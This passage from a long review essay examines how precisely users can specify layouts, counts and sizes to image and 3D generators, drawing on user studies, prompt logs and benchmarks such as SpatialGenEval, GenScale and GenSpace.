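They conclude that a more capable model encourages more effort, but under their formula this holds only while θs is less than about 2.7 times k. With s = 1 and k = 0.1, raising θ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the best effort from 3.2 to 2.4, because the user reaches a good picture sooner. The longer prompts in the experiment therefore need another explanation. Participants had to submit ten prompts, and the bonus gave them a reason to keep adding detail.

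Another of the formula's predictions fits the data better. The gap between strong and weak performers was smaller with DALL-E 3.

The targets were stock pictures rather than model outputs, so these results reflect both how well users could steer each model and what the model could produce. DALL-E 3 may have scored higher partly because it could produce images that DALL-E 2 could not.

### What hidden rewriting did

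By default, OpenAI's interface to DALL-E 3 sent each prompt to GPT-4, which added detail or restructured the text without showing the user. Jahani and colleagues suppressed most of this rewriting in the plain DALL-E 3 group, using a hidden instruction to leave the prompt alone, and allowed it in the other DALL-E 3 group.

Participants whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote beat DALL-E 2 users by only 0.0069, so the rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of the better model (95% confidence interval: 40% to 76%). The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning.

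GPT-4 could not see the target, so its additions to the prompt were guesses. Users also find it harder to learn from mistakes when these changes are hidden. A user who changes the desk's position in the prompt and gets a different room cannot tell whether the image generator or GPT-4's rewriting caused it.

Jahani and colleagues do not conclude that automatic rewriting is always harmful. Their participants wanted faithful copies, but the rewriter was meant to produce attractive, detailed pictures. Someone with no particular bedroom in mind may welcome the additions.

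### Counting attempts in ArtWhisperer

In *ArtWhisperer*, Vodrahalli and Zou (2023) measured steerability by the number of attempts people need. They published an online game in which players saw a target image and prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 to reproduce it. After every attempt, the game showed a CLIP-based similarity score from 0 to 100. From March to May 2023, it recorded 51,026 attempts on 191 targets.

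Vodrahalli and Zou simulated how many attempts it takes on average to reach the top band of scores, which begins at 81. They sorted the scores into five bands of about 20 points, counted how often players moved from one band to another, and based the simulation on these frequencies. Averaging the recorded attempts would have made hard targets look easy, because some players stopped before they got a good score.

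In an invented example with two bands below the top, each attempt from the middle band has a 10% chance of reaching the top and a 20% chance of falling to the low band. Each attempt from the low band has a 25% chance of returning to the middle. Otherwise, the player stays in the same band. A player in the middle band then needs 18 attempts on average to reach the top, compared with 10 if nobody ever fell back. The measure therefore includes the extra attempts needed to recover from revisions that make a picture worse. Such revisions were common in the game, where changing a prompt raised the score 48.6% of the time.

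The calculation assumes that only the current band matters. It treats a player on their twentieth attempt like one on their second, and it assumes that players who quit would have done as well as those who stayed.

Players needed the fewest attempts for pictures of cities, nature, landmarks and famous people, and the most for fantasy scenes, human art and AI-generated images. Vodrahalli and Zou suggest that the model was trained mostly on real-world pictures, and that the prompts used to make AI-generated images name artists and styles most players do not know. For those images, the players lacked the vocabulary, even though suitable words existed. But the ranking depends on the measure, since nature pictures also had the lowest average score of any category.

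Average scores rose from 51.9 on the first prompt to 70.3 on the last, a clearer improvement than Vafa and colleagues found. Progress was easier in the game because players saw a score, were not limited to five attempts, and could stop after a good result. The game also used the same random noise for every attempt at a target, so only changes in the words changed the picture. Before the game, Vodrahalli and Zou had tried 50 noise patterns for each target and kept the one with which the original caption produced the picture closest to the target.

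Players' scores rose, but their final prompts for a target differed from one another about as much as their first ones. Different wordings can evidently convey what matters about a picture. Each player mostly made small changes to their own first prompt, even when it had scored badly.

Vodrahalli and Zou also had GPT-4 play, with the same kind of feedback as people. It needed no more attempts than people did in any category, and its scores kept rising until about the fifteenth attempt. Since it used the same generator and targets, at least some of the attempts people needed were due to how they wrote and revised their prompts.

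### What copying a picture leaves out

Copying a target image demands much more exactness than most people want from a picture. The user must match the folds in the bedspread and the pattern of the curtains as well as the position of the desk. In Wagner and colleagues' terms, the task's specificity is close to the maximum, whereas someone furnishing a room would accept many different bedspreads. The 60% dissatisfaction rate therefore does not estimate how often ordinary prompts fail.

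In other ways the task is easier than ordinary prompting. The participant can look at the target, count the chairs and check which wall the desk is on, so the gulf of envisioning does not apply. Vafa and colleagues also used targets that were typical outputs of the model, so participants rarely had to work against its defaults.

No prompt can fully determine a picture when the system hides the random noise used to generate it. Image generators produce this noise from a number called the seed. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo has about 4.3 billion possible seeds, so specifying one takes 32 bits, or a ten-digit number. Even a participant who typed the original caption would almost never have gotten the original seed, so a perfect description would not have earned full marks from the judges.

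Vafa and colleagues tested the effect by restricting this model to a few seeds. When every picture used the target's own seed, participants got closer to their targets, but the restricted model could no longer come as close to pictures made by other generators. In a separate survey, they let participants choose any seed. This made little difference because participants had no way of knowing which seed was right. Average similarity was 0.674 with the choice and 0.672 without it.

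The similarity scores also have limits. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?*, Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues ask whether such automatic measures agree with human judgement at all. In ArtWhisperer, the correlation between the game's score and players' ratings was 0.58. Vafa and colleagues repeated their analysis with CLIP and DreamSim and found patterns consistent with their human ratings.

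The models in these experiments are now outdated, and no one appears to have published a replication with the image generators of 2026. Newer models that follow instructions more closely should reduce the share of failures caused by the model not following the prompt, and researchers can estimate that improvement without users. A more capable generator can also be harder to steer, because it can produce more pictures that the user has to rule out. Vafa and colleagues did not find DALL-E 3 harder to steer than DALL-E 2.

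All three experiments scored pictures as a whole, so they give indirect evidence about the furniture plan. A copy with all the furniture in the right place but the wrong lighting could score lower than one with the right atmosphere but the desk on the wrong wall. A more direct test would give participants a floor plan as the target and have judges compare only positions and sizes.

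## Observation of how people prompt in practice

People who prompt for their own purposes have no target picture on the screen, and some have only a rough idea of what they want. To study them, researchers either watch a few people as they prompt or collect prompts from many.

### Building worlds in Marble

Pyae watched 24 people build 3D worlds of their own choice with Marble, World Labs' text-to-3D system. Most were students who knew tools such as ChatGPT well but had little experience of virtual reality. Marble also accepted other kinds of input, but Pyae allowed only text, to see how people put spatial ideas into words. Participants thought aloud as they planned, prompted, waited, explored and revised. The task lasted 30 to 45 minutes and a world usually took 8 to 16 minutes to generate, so even a 45-minute session with no exploring had time for only two to five worlds.

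Participants' first prompts mostly listed things and moods, such as "sunset background, pine trees, waves crashing" or "modern house on the tree like a bird's nest". Marble turned them into detailed worlds that often matched the theme, and one participant called the result "pretty much spot on".

Revisions mostly added content, such as "night time", "Add Asian people and festival" and "add beach chairs and bungalows". The last example does not specify the number of bungalows, their size or their distance from the water. Participants tended to revise this way even when they were unhappy with the layout or scale. They found themes easier to put into words than layout or scale, which Pyae describes as asymmetric expressibility.

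Some participants tried to control the arrangement. One, who had started with a family gathering in a lobby at Christmas, later asked for "only one table and some sofa. 3 peoples are sitting on sofa". Marble did not reliably produce those numbers or that grouping.

### Why refinement broke down

Participants often knew what they wanted to change but never saw the change made. Several could not find the buttons for revising or reusing a prompt, and the researcher had to show one of them which button to use. Marble showed little sign of progress while it worked, so people wondered whether it had frozen. Some missed the notice that their world was ready. A few worlds took more than half an hour to generate. One participant noticed that a single prompt had used 2,000 credits, and then did not have enough left for a third world.

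Marble also did not let users move individual objects. Every revision regenerated the whole world, so a small correction took as long as a fresh start. One participant added details to a prompt, saw no difference in the second world, then wrote a new prompt from scratch and got exactly what they wanted.

Pyae concludes that the system's design, rather than the users' limitations, caused these breakdowns. The evidence for this is good, since a hidden button or a 16-minute wait would hinder a skilled prompter too. But the same obstacles make it harder to explain why people left out the layout, because someone who gets two or three attempts has little chance to learn how to describe a room.

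### Whether language was the cause

Pyae also concludes that asymmetric expressibility comes from the limits of language, not from a lack of skill. The study cannot establish this, because everyone used text, with no drawings or floor plans for comparison, and there was no group of experienced prompters or 3D designers. Pyae acknowledges that only longer studies could show whether the difficulty fades with expertise.

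The prompts show that some failures come from the model. "Only one table" is clear regardless of the grammar around it, so if the generated world has several tables, the error comes from the model.

Omissions are harder to interpret, and participants mostly omitted layout and scale. The person who added bungalows may not have thought about where to put them, may have trusted Marble to place them sensibly, or may have pictured the exact spot but not found words for it. Language would be the obstacle only in the last case. Thinking aloud could reveal such a case if participants said that they could picture the place but not describe it. But the remarks about wording that Pyae quotes are mostly about grammar and sentence form. One participant asked whether Marble would work with "broken English", and another struggled to construct English sentences, although the study required fluency. Their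 trouble was partly with English, and they might have described a layout better in their first language.

Themes may also seem easier to express because they require less precision. Many different beach scenes fit "sunset background, pine trees, waves crashing", and a user without a firm picture in mind will accept most of them. A fairer test would compare how well users can describe a layout and an equally specific mood.

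Exact moods can be hard to convey too. *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) discusses designers who generate app and website screens from text. A designer who asks for a "trustworthy" page may have in mind the color blue, traditional lettering or more white space. The word leaves the model to choose among quite different designs.

Participants also seemed to learn. Over time, their prompts used more of the vocabulary of AI-written ones, including terms for style, lighting and space. If people can pick up spatial phrasing within one session, a lack of skill probably accounts for some of the difficulty.

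Pyae may be right that language is part of the cause. In Clark and Krych's study, which involved no AI, directors gave poor taped instructions for Lego models they could see and touch. The Marble sessions establish a pattern in what people write, but several causes could produce it.

### Talking to an agent in virtual reality

*How People Prompt Generative AI to Create Interactive VR Scenes* (Aghel Manesh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removed two of these uncertainties in a study of spoken prompts. Twenty-two participants watched short videos of how a virtual room should change, then told what they believed was an AI agent to make each change. An experimenter actually changed the scene from a hidden control panel. Half the participants stood in the room with a virtual-reality headset, and half viewed it on a laptop. They gave 786 prompts for 32 changes. Because participants had seen the goal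 and no model could misread them, the prompts show what people say when they already know what they want.

Participants still left a lot out of their prompts. The first task after training was to create a table, and the paper prints all 22 answers. They range from "Generate a table" to "Make a black table drop down from the sky". Eleven specify where in the room the table should go, usually "in front of me" or "here". One gives a rough distance, and none gives a measurement of the table itself.

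The method encouraged such brevity. The experimenter moved the scene to the next prepared state whatever the participant said, so a vague prompt worked as well as an exact one. At a few steps, the prepared state was deliberately wrong, and some participants then became much more explicit.

Aghel Manesh and colleagues infer from the prompts what participants assumed the agent already knew:

- It could see the room. In 294 prompts, participants referred to the position of an object or a part of the scene, as in "near the table".
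- It knew where the speaker was, what they were looking at and where they were pointing. People wearing the headset gestured in about a fifth of cases.
- It remembered earlier states of the room, so "Move it back" was enough.
- It knew how ordinary things behave. Participants generally did not say what size furniture should be or that it should stand on the floor. When a door slid upwards, one participant asked for it to open "in a common sense way".

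The last assumption is a set of implicit constraints, many of which a model can learn from pictures of ordinary rooms. But the model cannot learn from them where a particular speaker is pointing, so "Put a desk here" is nearly useless in a text box, even though it is fairly exact when the speaker points to a spot.

When participants did describe size, they could use a comparison instead of a number. One asked for a coffee table "around the same length of the couch". Directions caused more trouble because some participants at the laptop did not know whether "left" meant their own left, the agent's or the object's. The phrase "left of the chair" has the same ambiguity.

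Several people left details out on purpose. One gave the agent a rough idea of where something should go and planned to adjust it in a second step. Another wanted to give more detail but found it "difficult to say in detail in one prompt", so wording was also an obstacle. Starting roughly makes sense when corrections take a few seconds, but in Marble the second step took 8 to 16 minutes and replaced everything. Some of Pyae's participants may have been saving the layout for a later round they never reached.

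### Architects and other designers

If architects also struggle with prompts, a lack of spatial vocabulary is a less likely cause, because they learn to think in plans and have precise words for them. In *Using Text-to-Image Generation for Architectural Design Ideation*, Paananen, Oppenlaender and Visuri (2023) asked 17 architecture students to develop a concept for a culture centre. Each student had to produce a floor plan, an interior view and a sample of the facade material using Midjourney, Stable Diffusion or DALL-E.

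The floor plans were especially difficult. Students expected black-and-white plan drawings but usually got coloured or three-dimensional pictures, some with missing doors or sharp-cornered rooms. They tried "plan drawing" and "plan view" in place of "floorplan" and changed the order of the words. One said you had to "forget the architectural terms" to get useful pictures. The students had the right vocabulary, but the models of early 2023 could not use it. Paananen and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few well-labelled floor plans.

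The study provides less evidence about exact proportions, because the task was to explore early ideas. Its published prompts, such as "floor plan of zaha hadid wooden culture center", name materials, styles and seasons, but none gives a dimension. One student suggested a system that would generate suitable designs from a floor area and a number of floors. The students could already type such numbers into a prompt, but with no guarantee that the model would treat them as requirements.

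Designers in other fields report a difficulty closer to the one Pyae describes. *Brickify* (2025) reports interviews with six design experts about their recent work with text-to-image tools. The experts found it hard to express how elements of a design relate in scale, hierarchy and distance. They work with such relations every day, so inexperience with design is unlikely to explain the difficulty, though inexperience with prompting could. The interviews also cannot show what a model would have done with an exact description.

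Park and colleagues rely on an earlier study in which interface designers reworded their prompts many times and were still only partly satisfied. Like Pyae, they conclude that the problem is plain text as an input, rather than users still learning to prompt. But people also reword prompts many times while they are learning, so the observation fits either explanation.

Models may also handle some attributes better than others. *Words, Spaces and Generative AI* (2026) describes a study in which Çelik gave several image generators standardised prompts for traditional buildings in Turkey, Japan and Mexico. The generators got the main shapes and materials roughly right but simplified how the buildings organise space. Because the prompts were standardised, users' phrasing cannot explain that difference. A user of such a model would find materials easier to control than layout even if they described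 both equally well.

### What the Midjourney logs record

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023), in *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, collected prompts from a public Midjourney channel in early 2023. After cleaning the data, they had 169,620 prompts from 30,394 users. A program grouped consecutive similar prompts into 107,051 threads, each meant to contain one user's attempts at one picture. The average thread had only 1.58 prompts.

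Midjourney answered each prompt with four pictures, and users could request a larger version of any they liked. They did so for a quarter of the prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat this as a sign of satisfaction, though they note that people sometimes enlarge a picture because it is funny. The successful prompts differed slightly from the rest:

| Average per prompt | User enlarged a picture | User did not |
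|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 16.7 | 14.8 |
| Share of "magic words" | 10.9% | 9.6% |
| Share of repeated words | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Perplexity | 2,173 | 2,855 |

Magic words are popular additions to prompts, such as "8K" and "highly detailed", that barely describe what the scene contains. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text.

In the 645 threads with at least ten prompts, users' prompts became more like the successful ones in style. They grew longer, with more repetition and more magic words, and their perplexity fell. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's tangram game, descriptions got shorter instead, because both partners learned the names. Midjourney did not learn from the exchange, so the user had to do all the adapting.

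Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations. Users may see from a picture that they left something out, and add it. They may also drift towards wording that gets better pictures from the model, whether or not it describes their idea more fully. Longer and more complex sentences fit the first explanation, and magic words fit the second. The researchers think both occur but do not estimate how much each contributes. The fall in perplexity is weak evidence for either, because longer texts tend to have lower perplexity.

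They also found that prompts got longer in threads that began with a short prompt and shorter in threads that began with a long one, and they took this as a sign that users converge on a good length. Some of this would happen by chance, because an unusually short prompt is likely to be followed by a longer one.

All these effects are small. A program given only the prompt predicted with 58% accuracy whether the user had enlarged a picture, compared with 50% by chance. The long threads are also only 0.6% of the total and come from unusually persistent users.

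The analysis does not test asymmetric expressibility, because it does not count words for position or size. The researchers also removed prompts that contained reference pictures and excluded settings such as the aspect ratio, a numerical setting for the picture's proportions. The results therefore leave out users who found words inadequate and turned to another control channel.

### Comparing think-aloud sessions with logs

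One thread in the Midjourney data begins with a logo of a walking tiger. The user then asks for a white background, makes the tiger run, and finally has it jump with its mouth open, in gold and black. It is unclear from the log whether the user wanted a jumping tiger all along and left it out of the early prompts, or whether the earlier pictures changed what they wanted.

A think-aloud session can distinguish the two, because participants describe their idea before they type anything. It also records why people stop. A researcher who saw only a log of Marble prompts might count a user who made two worlds and left as satisfied. In Pyae's sessions, the reason for stopping could be a lack of credits or a button the participant never found.

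But a study of 24 volunteers, mostly students, cannot show how common any of these reasons is among Marble's users. Pyae mostly reports individual cases, and two researchers sorted the transcripts into themes by discussion, without measuring how often they agreed. Pyae acknowledges that explaining every decision to an observer may also change the decisions. Participants may have thought harder about their wording than they would at home, in which case ordinary prompts could leave out even more.

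Logs record how thousands of people prompt for pictures they want for their own reasons, with no researcher watching. They are good evidence that prompts change in a consistent direction. To learn whether the changes bring pictures closer to what users want, researchers would have to ask some of those users what they had in mind before they saw the first result.

### Whether prompting skill still matters

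Early studies found that inexperienced people prompted badly. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that people without AI expertise who tried to design prompts for language models experimented opportunistically rather than systematically, and expected the model to resolve ambiguous instructions as a person would. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found that 120 beginning programmers struggled to write and edit prompts, even though the problems were at their level and they did not have to judge for themselves whether the resulting code was correct.

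Both studies used models that are now far out of date, and some techniques that helped such models have lost their value. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested several prompting techniques, including adding worked examples and telling the model to reason step by step, on 218 programming tasks. They used older and newer versions of three model families. The techniques helped GPT-4o less than they had helped GPT-3.5, and sometimes made its results worse, but Qwen2.5 still benefited a great deal from examples. All these models are old by 2026 standards.

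A prompting technique can help by coaxing a better answer out of the model or by giving it information about the desired result. Rudyk and colleagues partly repeated an experiment by Khojah and colleagues, in which two additions to the prompt clearly improved correctness. These were a pair of worked examples and the function's signature, which lists the inputs the function should accept. Both give the model information about the program the user wants. Instructions to think step by step or act as a good developer add no such information, and neither had a clear effect on correctness. Better models may make coaxing unnecessary, but they still need any information they cannot infer. In Jahani and colleagues' experiment with image generators, detailed prompts helped more with the newer model than with the older one.

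Experience still seems to help a little. Anthropic (2026) reports that people who have used its chatbot Claude for longer attempt more valuable tasks and get successful responses more often. According to The Decoder, their advantage is about four percentage points when adjusted for the type of task, the model, the use and the country. Practice may explain this, or people who get poor results may stop using Claude, leaving the more successful ones among the long-term users.

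The measure also depends on what users reveal. Anthropic had Claude judge from each transcript whether the conversation had achieved its goal, so a conversation could count as a success even if the user quietly accepted something other than what they had in mind.

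## Tests of whether models obey spatial and size instructions

Benchmarks test whether models follow instructions that clearly state an arrangement or a size. Observing ordinary prompting reveals little about this, because users may leave such instructions out. The rates of prompt-output misalignment in the target experiments suggested that models ignore some good descriptions, but the participants in those experiments chose the wording themselves.

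### How benchmarks score pictures

GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, uses short prompts such as "a photo of a toothbrush below a pizza". An object detector draws a box around each object in the generated picture, and a program compares the boxes. Many newer benchmarks instead put questions about the picture to a vision-language model, which answers in words. Such a model can judge relations that boxes do not capture, such as one object partly hiding another.

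Both kinds of judge make mistakes. If a judge passes a share s of the correct pictures and a share f of the wrong ones, then

measured score = f + (s − f) × true score

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, two models that really get 80% and 40% of pictures right score 74% and 42%. The judge's errors shrink the gap from 40 points to 32.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, found such shrinkage in practice. They labelled 6,240 pictures by hand, mostly by counting items such as chairs or drawers, and compared automatic judges with these labels on a subset. Every judging method they tried understated the difference between the generators Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. When they added a third generator, Z-Image, all four methods they tested ranked it and FLUX.2-dev in the opposite order from people. Uniform errors can't reverse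 a ranking as long as s is greater than f, so the judges must have erred differently on different models' pictures. This can happen when one model's pictures are harder to count. People found 88% of Qwen-Image's traffic-light pictures clear enough to count, but only 16% of FLUX.2-dev's, and a judge that has to return a number may pass a picture in which the lights have merged.

Judges can also become outdated as models improve, so old benchmarks may underrate new models. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to recheck pictures that GenEval's detector had marked as wrong, and the results differed for some pictures in every category, including counting and position. In one case, the detector had found only two of three apples.

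Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, made a vision-language judge more reliable by having it mark its evidence on the picture. To count blue caps, for example, the judge draws a box around each cap and checks the boxes one at a time, then a program adds them up. With this method, the judge's answers matched those of most human annotators on 91.5% of 117 difficult questions, compared with 68.4% when it answered directly.

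### Ten spatial skills in one prompt

The SpatialGenEval benchmark, introduced in *Everything in Its Place* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tests how models handle prompts that state many things at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its 1,230 prompts, each about 60 words long, and people then corrected them. Each prompt combines ten kinds of requirement. For example, one prompt describes a forest with an owl partly hidden by its tree hole, an oak much taller than a nearby log, and two squirrels facing each other.

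Each prompt comes with ten multiple-choice questions, one for each skill. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives the picture but not the prompt, and chooses one of four answers or "None". The picture passes a question if the judge answers correctly in at least four of five attempts. The table shows the results for three of the 23 models, including Seedream 4.0, which had the highest overall score.

| Skill | SDXL | GPT-Image-1 | Seedream 4.0 |
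|---|---|---|---|
| All named objects present | 25.7% | 56.3% | 59.9% |
| Colours, shapes and materials | 52.8% | 74.1% | 80.2% |
| Position | 32.0% | 53.3% | 57.2% |
| Orientation | 40.9% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Layout of a group | 49.3% | 70.4% | 70.1% |
| Comparison of size or number | 19.1% | 31.4% | 32.1% |
| Closeness | 50.7% | 66.8% | 68.3% |
| One object hiding another | 22.4% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
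| Motion | 56.7% | 80.9% | 83.0% |
| Cause and effect | 62.0% | 82.2% | 83.8% |
| Overall | 41.2% | 60.5% | 62.7% |

Models produced group layouts such as a row or a circle fairly well, but even the best models failed about two-thirds of the time on comparisons and hidden objects. Wang and colleagues describe these low scores as close to the 20% that random answers would earn, but a model can score below 20% because the judge can answer "None" when a picture matches none of the descriptions. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, scored 8.5% on including all the named objects.

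The judge may account for some of the failures. It agreed with people less often on questions about comparison, closeness and hidden objects (73% balanced accuracy) than on questions about objects and their attributes (87%). The voting rule adds to the problem, because a correct picture that the judge recognises as correct only 70% of the time passes just 53% of the time. However, scores for closeness were far higher than for the other two skills in its group, so the judge's errors are unlikely to explain all the failures.

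### Newer models and harder prompts

These models all date from 2025 or earlier. While preparing GenOlympiad (published in October 2026), Hu and colleagues tried a prompt for a still life of exactly eight objects with eight relations among them, such as a red cup to the left of a blue book, a green ball above a yellow box, and a pink eraser inside a white bowl. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 got everything right, but a Seedream model did not. The researchers kept the prompt as an example of a task too easy for their benchmark. This was a single trial, so it does not give a success rate.

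All eight relations were categorical, but the prompts that the models failed often required exact quantities. GPT-Image-2 and Seedream both failed to draw exactly 37 red sweets scattered on a table. Hu and colleagues also list a technical drawing among the prompts that leading models fail. The prompt describes a flat panel 300 units wide and 200 high, with sizes and coordinates for its holes and slots. This is much like the bedroom plan written out in numbers, and it leaves little unspecified.

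The finished benchmark has 801 prompts. Under its strict scoring, a picture earns credit only if it meets every requirement.

| System | All prompts | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2% | 5.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0% | 24.3% | 12.5% |
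| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9% | 17.1% | 11.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5% | 40.8% | 26.7% |

Hu and colleagues kept only prompts on which a panel of five leading models did badly, so these scores reflect the models' limits rather than their everyday performance. They acknowledge that this selection may also have lowered the scores of the five panel models. GPT-Image-2 was on the panel but GPT-Image-2.5 was not, so the selection may explain part of the improvement between them.

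GPT-6 Astra is a language model that drew its pictures by writing a program. A program can place a shape at exact coordinates, which may help explain its score for quantity and precision. The model could also search the web, and many of the prompts require calculation or factual knowledge, which language models are good at. Its pictures scored 4.61 out of 10 for appearance, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

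### Counting

Image generators still struggle to produce large numbers of objects. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) asked nine systems for between 1 and 100 objects. The score measures closeness to the requested number, so eight objects instead of ten would earn about 0.8. For prompts naming one kind of object, FLUX.2 [dev] averaged 0.56 when the number was 25 or less and 0.08 when it was above 75. None of the five commercial systems reached 0.75 even in the lower range. The benchmark makes counting harder than usual because half its prompts also ask for effects such as "blurry", "merged" or "cropped". The OpenAI pictures came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025, so they do not show what OpenAI's current models can do.

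Wadhwa and colleagues offer a simple model of why objects go missing. In their model, a picture has room for M separate objects of the right size, and the generator puts each of n objects in one of those places at random. Two objects in the same place merge into one, so the expected number lost is about n(n − 1)/2M. With 100 places, a request for ten objects loses about 0.4 of an object on average, and a request for thirty loses about four. Tripling the number of objects multiplies the loss by about nine.

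The model predicts that orderly placement should help, since each object in a grid has its own place. Prompts asking for a grid did score higher (0.45) than those asking for a natural scene (0.31) or a random arrangement (0.32). *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) reports a similar pattern for requests of 12 to 30 objects. People counted the requested number in 37% of the pictures in which Qwen-Image had drawn a complete grid, and in 13% of its other pictures. Neither result proves that collisions are the cause, because a grid may also improve the count in some other way.

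### Sizes that the user leaves unstated

The user in the bedroom example rejected an armchair nearly as large as the bed. *GenScale* (Li, Whitton and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether generators get such relative sizes right. Its several conditions differ in how much information about size the model receives. The table shows how often the two strongest generators produced a plausible size.

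| Task | Information about size | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects at different depths | None | 65.1% | 51.1% |
| Common objects side by side | None | 47.8% | 52.8% |
| Product with part of a person | Product's dimensions | 75.6% | 78.9% |
| Correcting a picture | Reference sizes, but no stated correction | 32.0% | 40.2% |
| Correcting a picture | Exact change needed | 33.7% | 66.3% |

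The two common-object conditions contain 400 prompts, each naming two to four objects. The largest object in each group is between 4 and 20 times as long as the smallest, but the prompts do not state any sizes, so the model has to supply them. Across both conditions, Nano Banana 2 did best, with 56.5% of pairs plausible, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large did worst, with 31%.

The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was given the objects' real sizes and had to allow for perspective. It rated a size as plausible if the object looked right to within about 20%. Nine people also rated 527 pairs on a five-point scale. The judge matched the majority rating 63% of the time and was within one point of it 97% of the time. An individual rater matched the consensus of the other raters 58% of the time, so the judge was about as consistent as a person. Neither was precise enough for small differences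 between models to be meaningful.

When the objects stood side by side, the models tended to draw small ones too large and large ones too small, which Li and colleagues call mean regression. A mug beside a wardrobe, for example, might be a fifth of the wardrobe's height instead of a twentieth. Mean regression accounted for almost all of Nano Banana 2's errors in that condition, 47.9 of 52.2 percentage points. Training photographs may contribute to this, since photographers usually frame an object to fill much of the picture, whatever its real size.

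When the prompt allowed different depths, generators put the smaller object closer to the camera in 79% of comparisons. A nearby mug can take up a lot of the picture without being implausibly large, and six of the seven models produced more plausible sizes in this condition. This tendency accounted for less than half of the two strongest models' errors. The arrangement may suit a user who wants a natural-looking photograph, but it does not suit one who wants a mug and a wardrobe against the same wall.

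GenScale provides only indirect evidence about the bedroom. Its common-object tests leave out comparisons between objects of nearly equal size, and the bed is less than twice as long as the desk. The tests also exclude chairs, because chairs vary too much in size for any one size to be clearly wrong.

### Sizes that the user states

In the product condition, Li and colleagues gave the models a photograph of a product and its dimensions, and asked for a picture of it with part or all of a person. GPT-Image-2 got 78.9% of the sizes right, well above the best model's 56.5% when sizes were unstated. But the improvement may not come from stating the dimensions, because the objects were different and the models also had a photograph to work from. The researchers also matched the product to the body part, so that products under 30 centimetres appeared with a hand and those over a metre with a whole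 person. The two sizes in each picture were therefore often fairly similar, and a drift towards typical sizes caused less error. A fair test would use the same products and photographs with and without the dimensions.

The correction conditions come closer to such a test. Li and colleagues selected 100 pictures in which one object had an implausible size and gave each model two versions of the task. In one, the model received reference sizes but was not told whether or how to change the picture. In the other, the instruction named the object to resize, the object to compare it with, the direction of the change and the exact factor.

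GPT-Image-2 produced a plausible size in 40.2% of cases without the exact instruction and 66.3% with it. Much of this model's difficulty therefore lay in working out the correction, though it still failed a third of the time when given the exact instruction. Nano Banana 2 barely improved, from 32.0% to 33.7%, so telling it what to change was not enough. The comparison does not isolate the effect of giving a number, because the exact instruction also identified the object and the direction.

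The baseline for these percentages is about 20%, which a model would score by returning every picture unchanged. Li and colleagues had selected the pictures for their implausible sizes, but when the judge rated the unedited pictures again, it found 20% of the sizes plausible.

Li and colleagues also built Rescale, a correction tool for any generator's output. It identifies the object with the wrong size and calculates how much to enlarge or shrink it. It then cuts the object out, fills in the background and reinserts the object at the new size. It checks the result and can repeat the process. In a test with human raters, the share of plausible sizes rose from 12% to 88% in 77 representative pictures and from 37% to 66% in 35 difficult ones. In the main experiments, Rescale received the automatic judge's scores and explanations, so the results do not show how well it finds errors unaided.

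### Stated distances and points of view

*GenSpace* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine image generators available in May 2025 follow stated measurements. Some prompts specified that two objects should be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 metres apart. Others specified how much larger one object should be than another, or how far away the camera should be.

Wang and colleagues scored the pictures by using several vision models to reconstruct each scene in three dimensions, then measuring the result. A distance earned full marks if it was within 33% of the request and none if it was off by more than 44%. DALL-E 3 had the best score for distances between objects, 41.9 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 41.3. GPT-4o scored 30.5 for differences in size.

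Even these low scores overstate how well the models followed the numbers. A model that always placed the objects 1.5 metres apart would get full marks for requests of 1.5 and 2 metres, and so score 50 without using the distance in the prompt. Wang and colleagues also found that changing the stated distance had little effect on GPT-4o's pictures.

Editing an existing picture was harder still. GPT-4o scored 10.0 when asked to move an object by one metre. Having a picture to start from therefore helps little when a user states the correction in metres.

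The measurements are rough. The reconstruction agreed with human labels on 71% of the pictures used to test distance and 65% of those used to test size. It outperformed general vision-language judges mainly in assessing directions and points of view.

Those tests help show whose left a model uses. When prompts specified the camera's point of view, GPT-4o almost always placed objects correctly to the left, to the right, in front or behind, scoring 94.6. When prompts specified an object's point of view, it scored 21.2 and often reversed left and right. GPT-4o tended to draw objects facing the viewer, which put the object's left on the right of the picture, but it still placed things according to the picture's left. In the earlier example, someone who asks for a lamp to the left of the chair will probably get it on the viewer's left, and adding "from the chair's point of view" may not help.

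GPT-4o confused left and right less often when the prompt gave the direction an object should face in the picture than when it gave the side the camera should view it from. Both wordings could specify the same picture, but the camera wording required an extra step of reasoning.

GPT-4o's image generator, also available as GPT-Image-1, scored only 53% on position in SpatialGenEval. The two benchmarks score pictures differently, but the gap between the results suggests that a model often gets a relation wrong in a prompt with nine other requirements, even when it can follow that relation alone. A user's description of all five pieces of furniture is closer to the longer prompt.

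### What a model can reach and whether it follows the request

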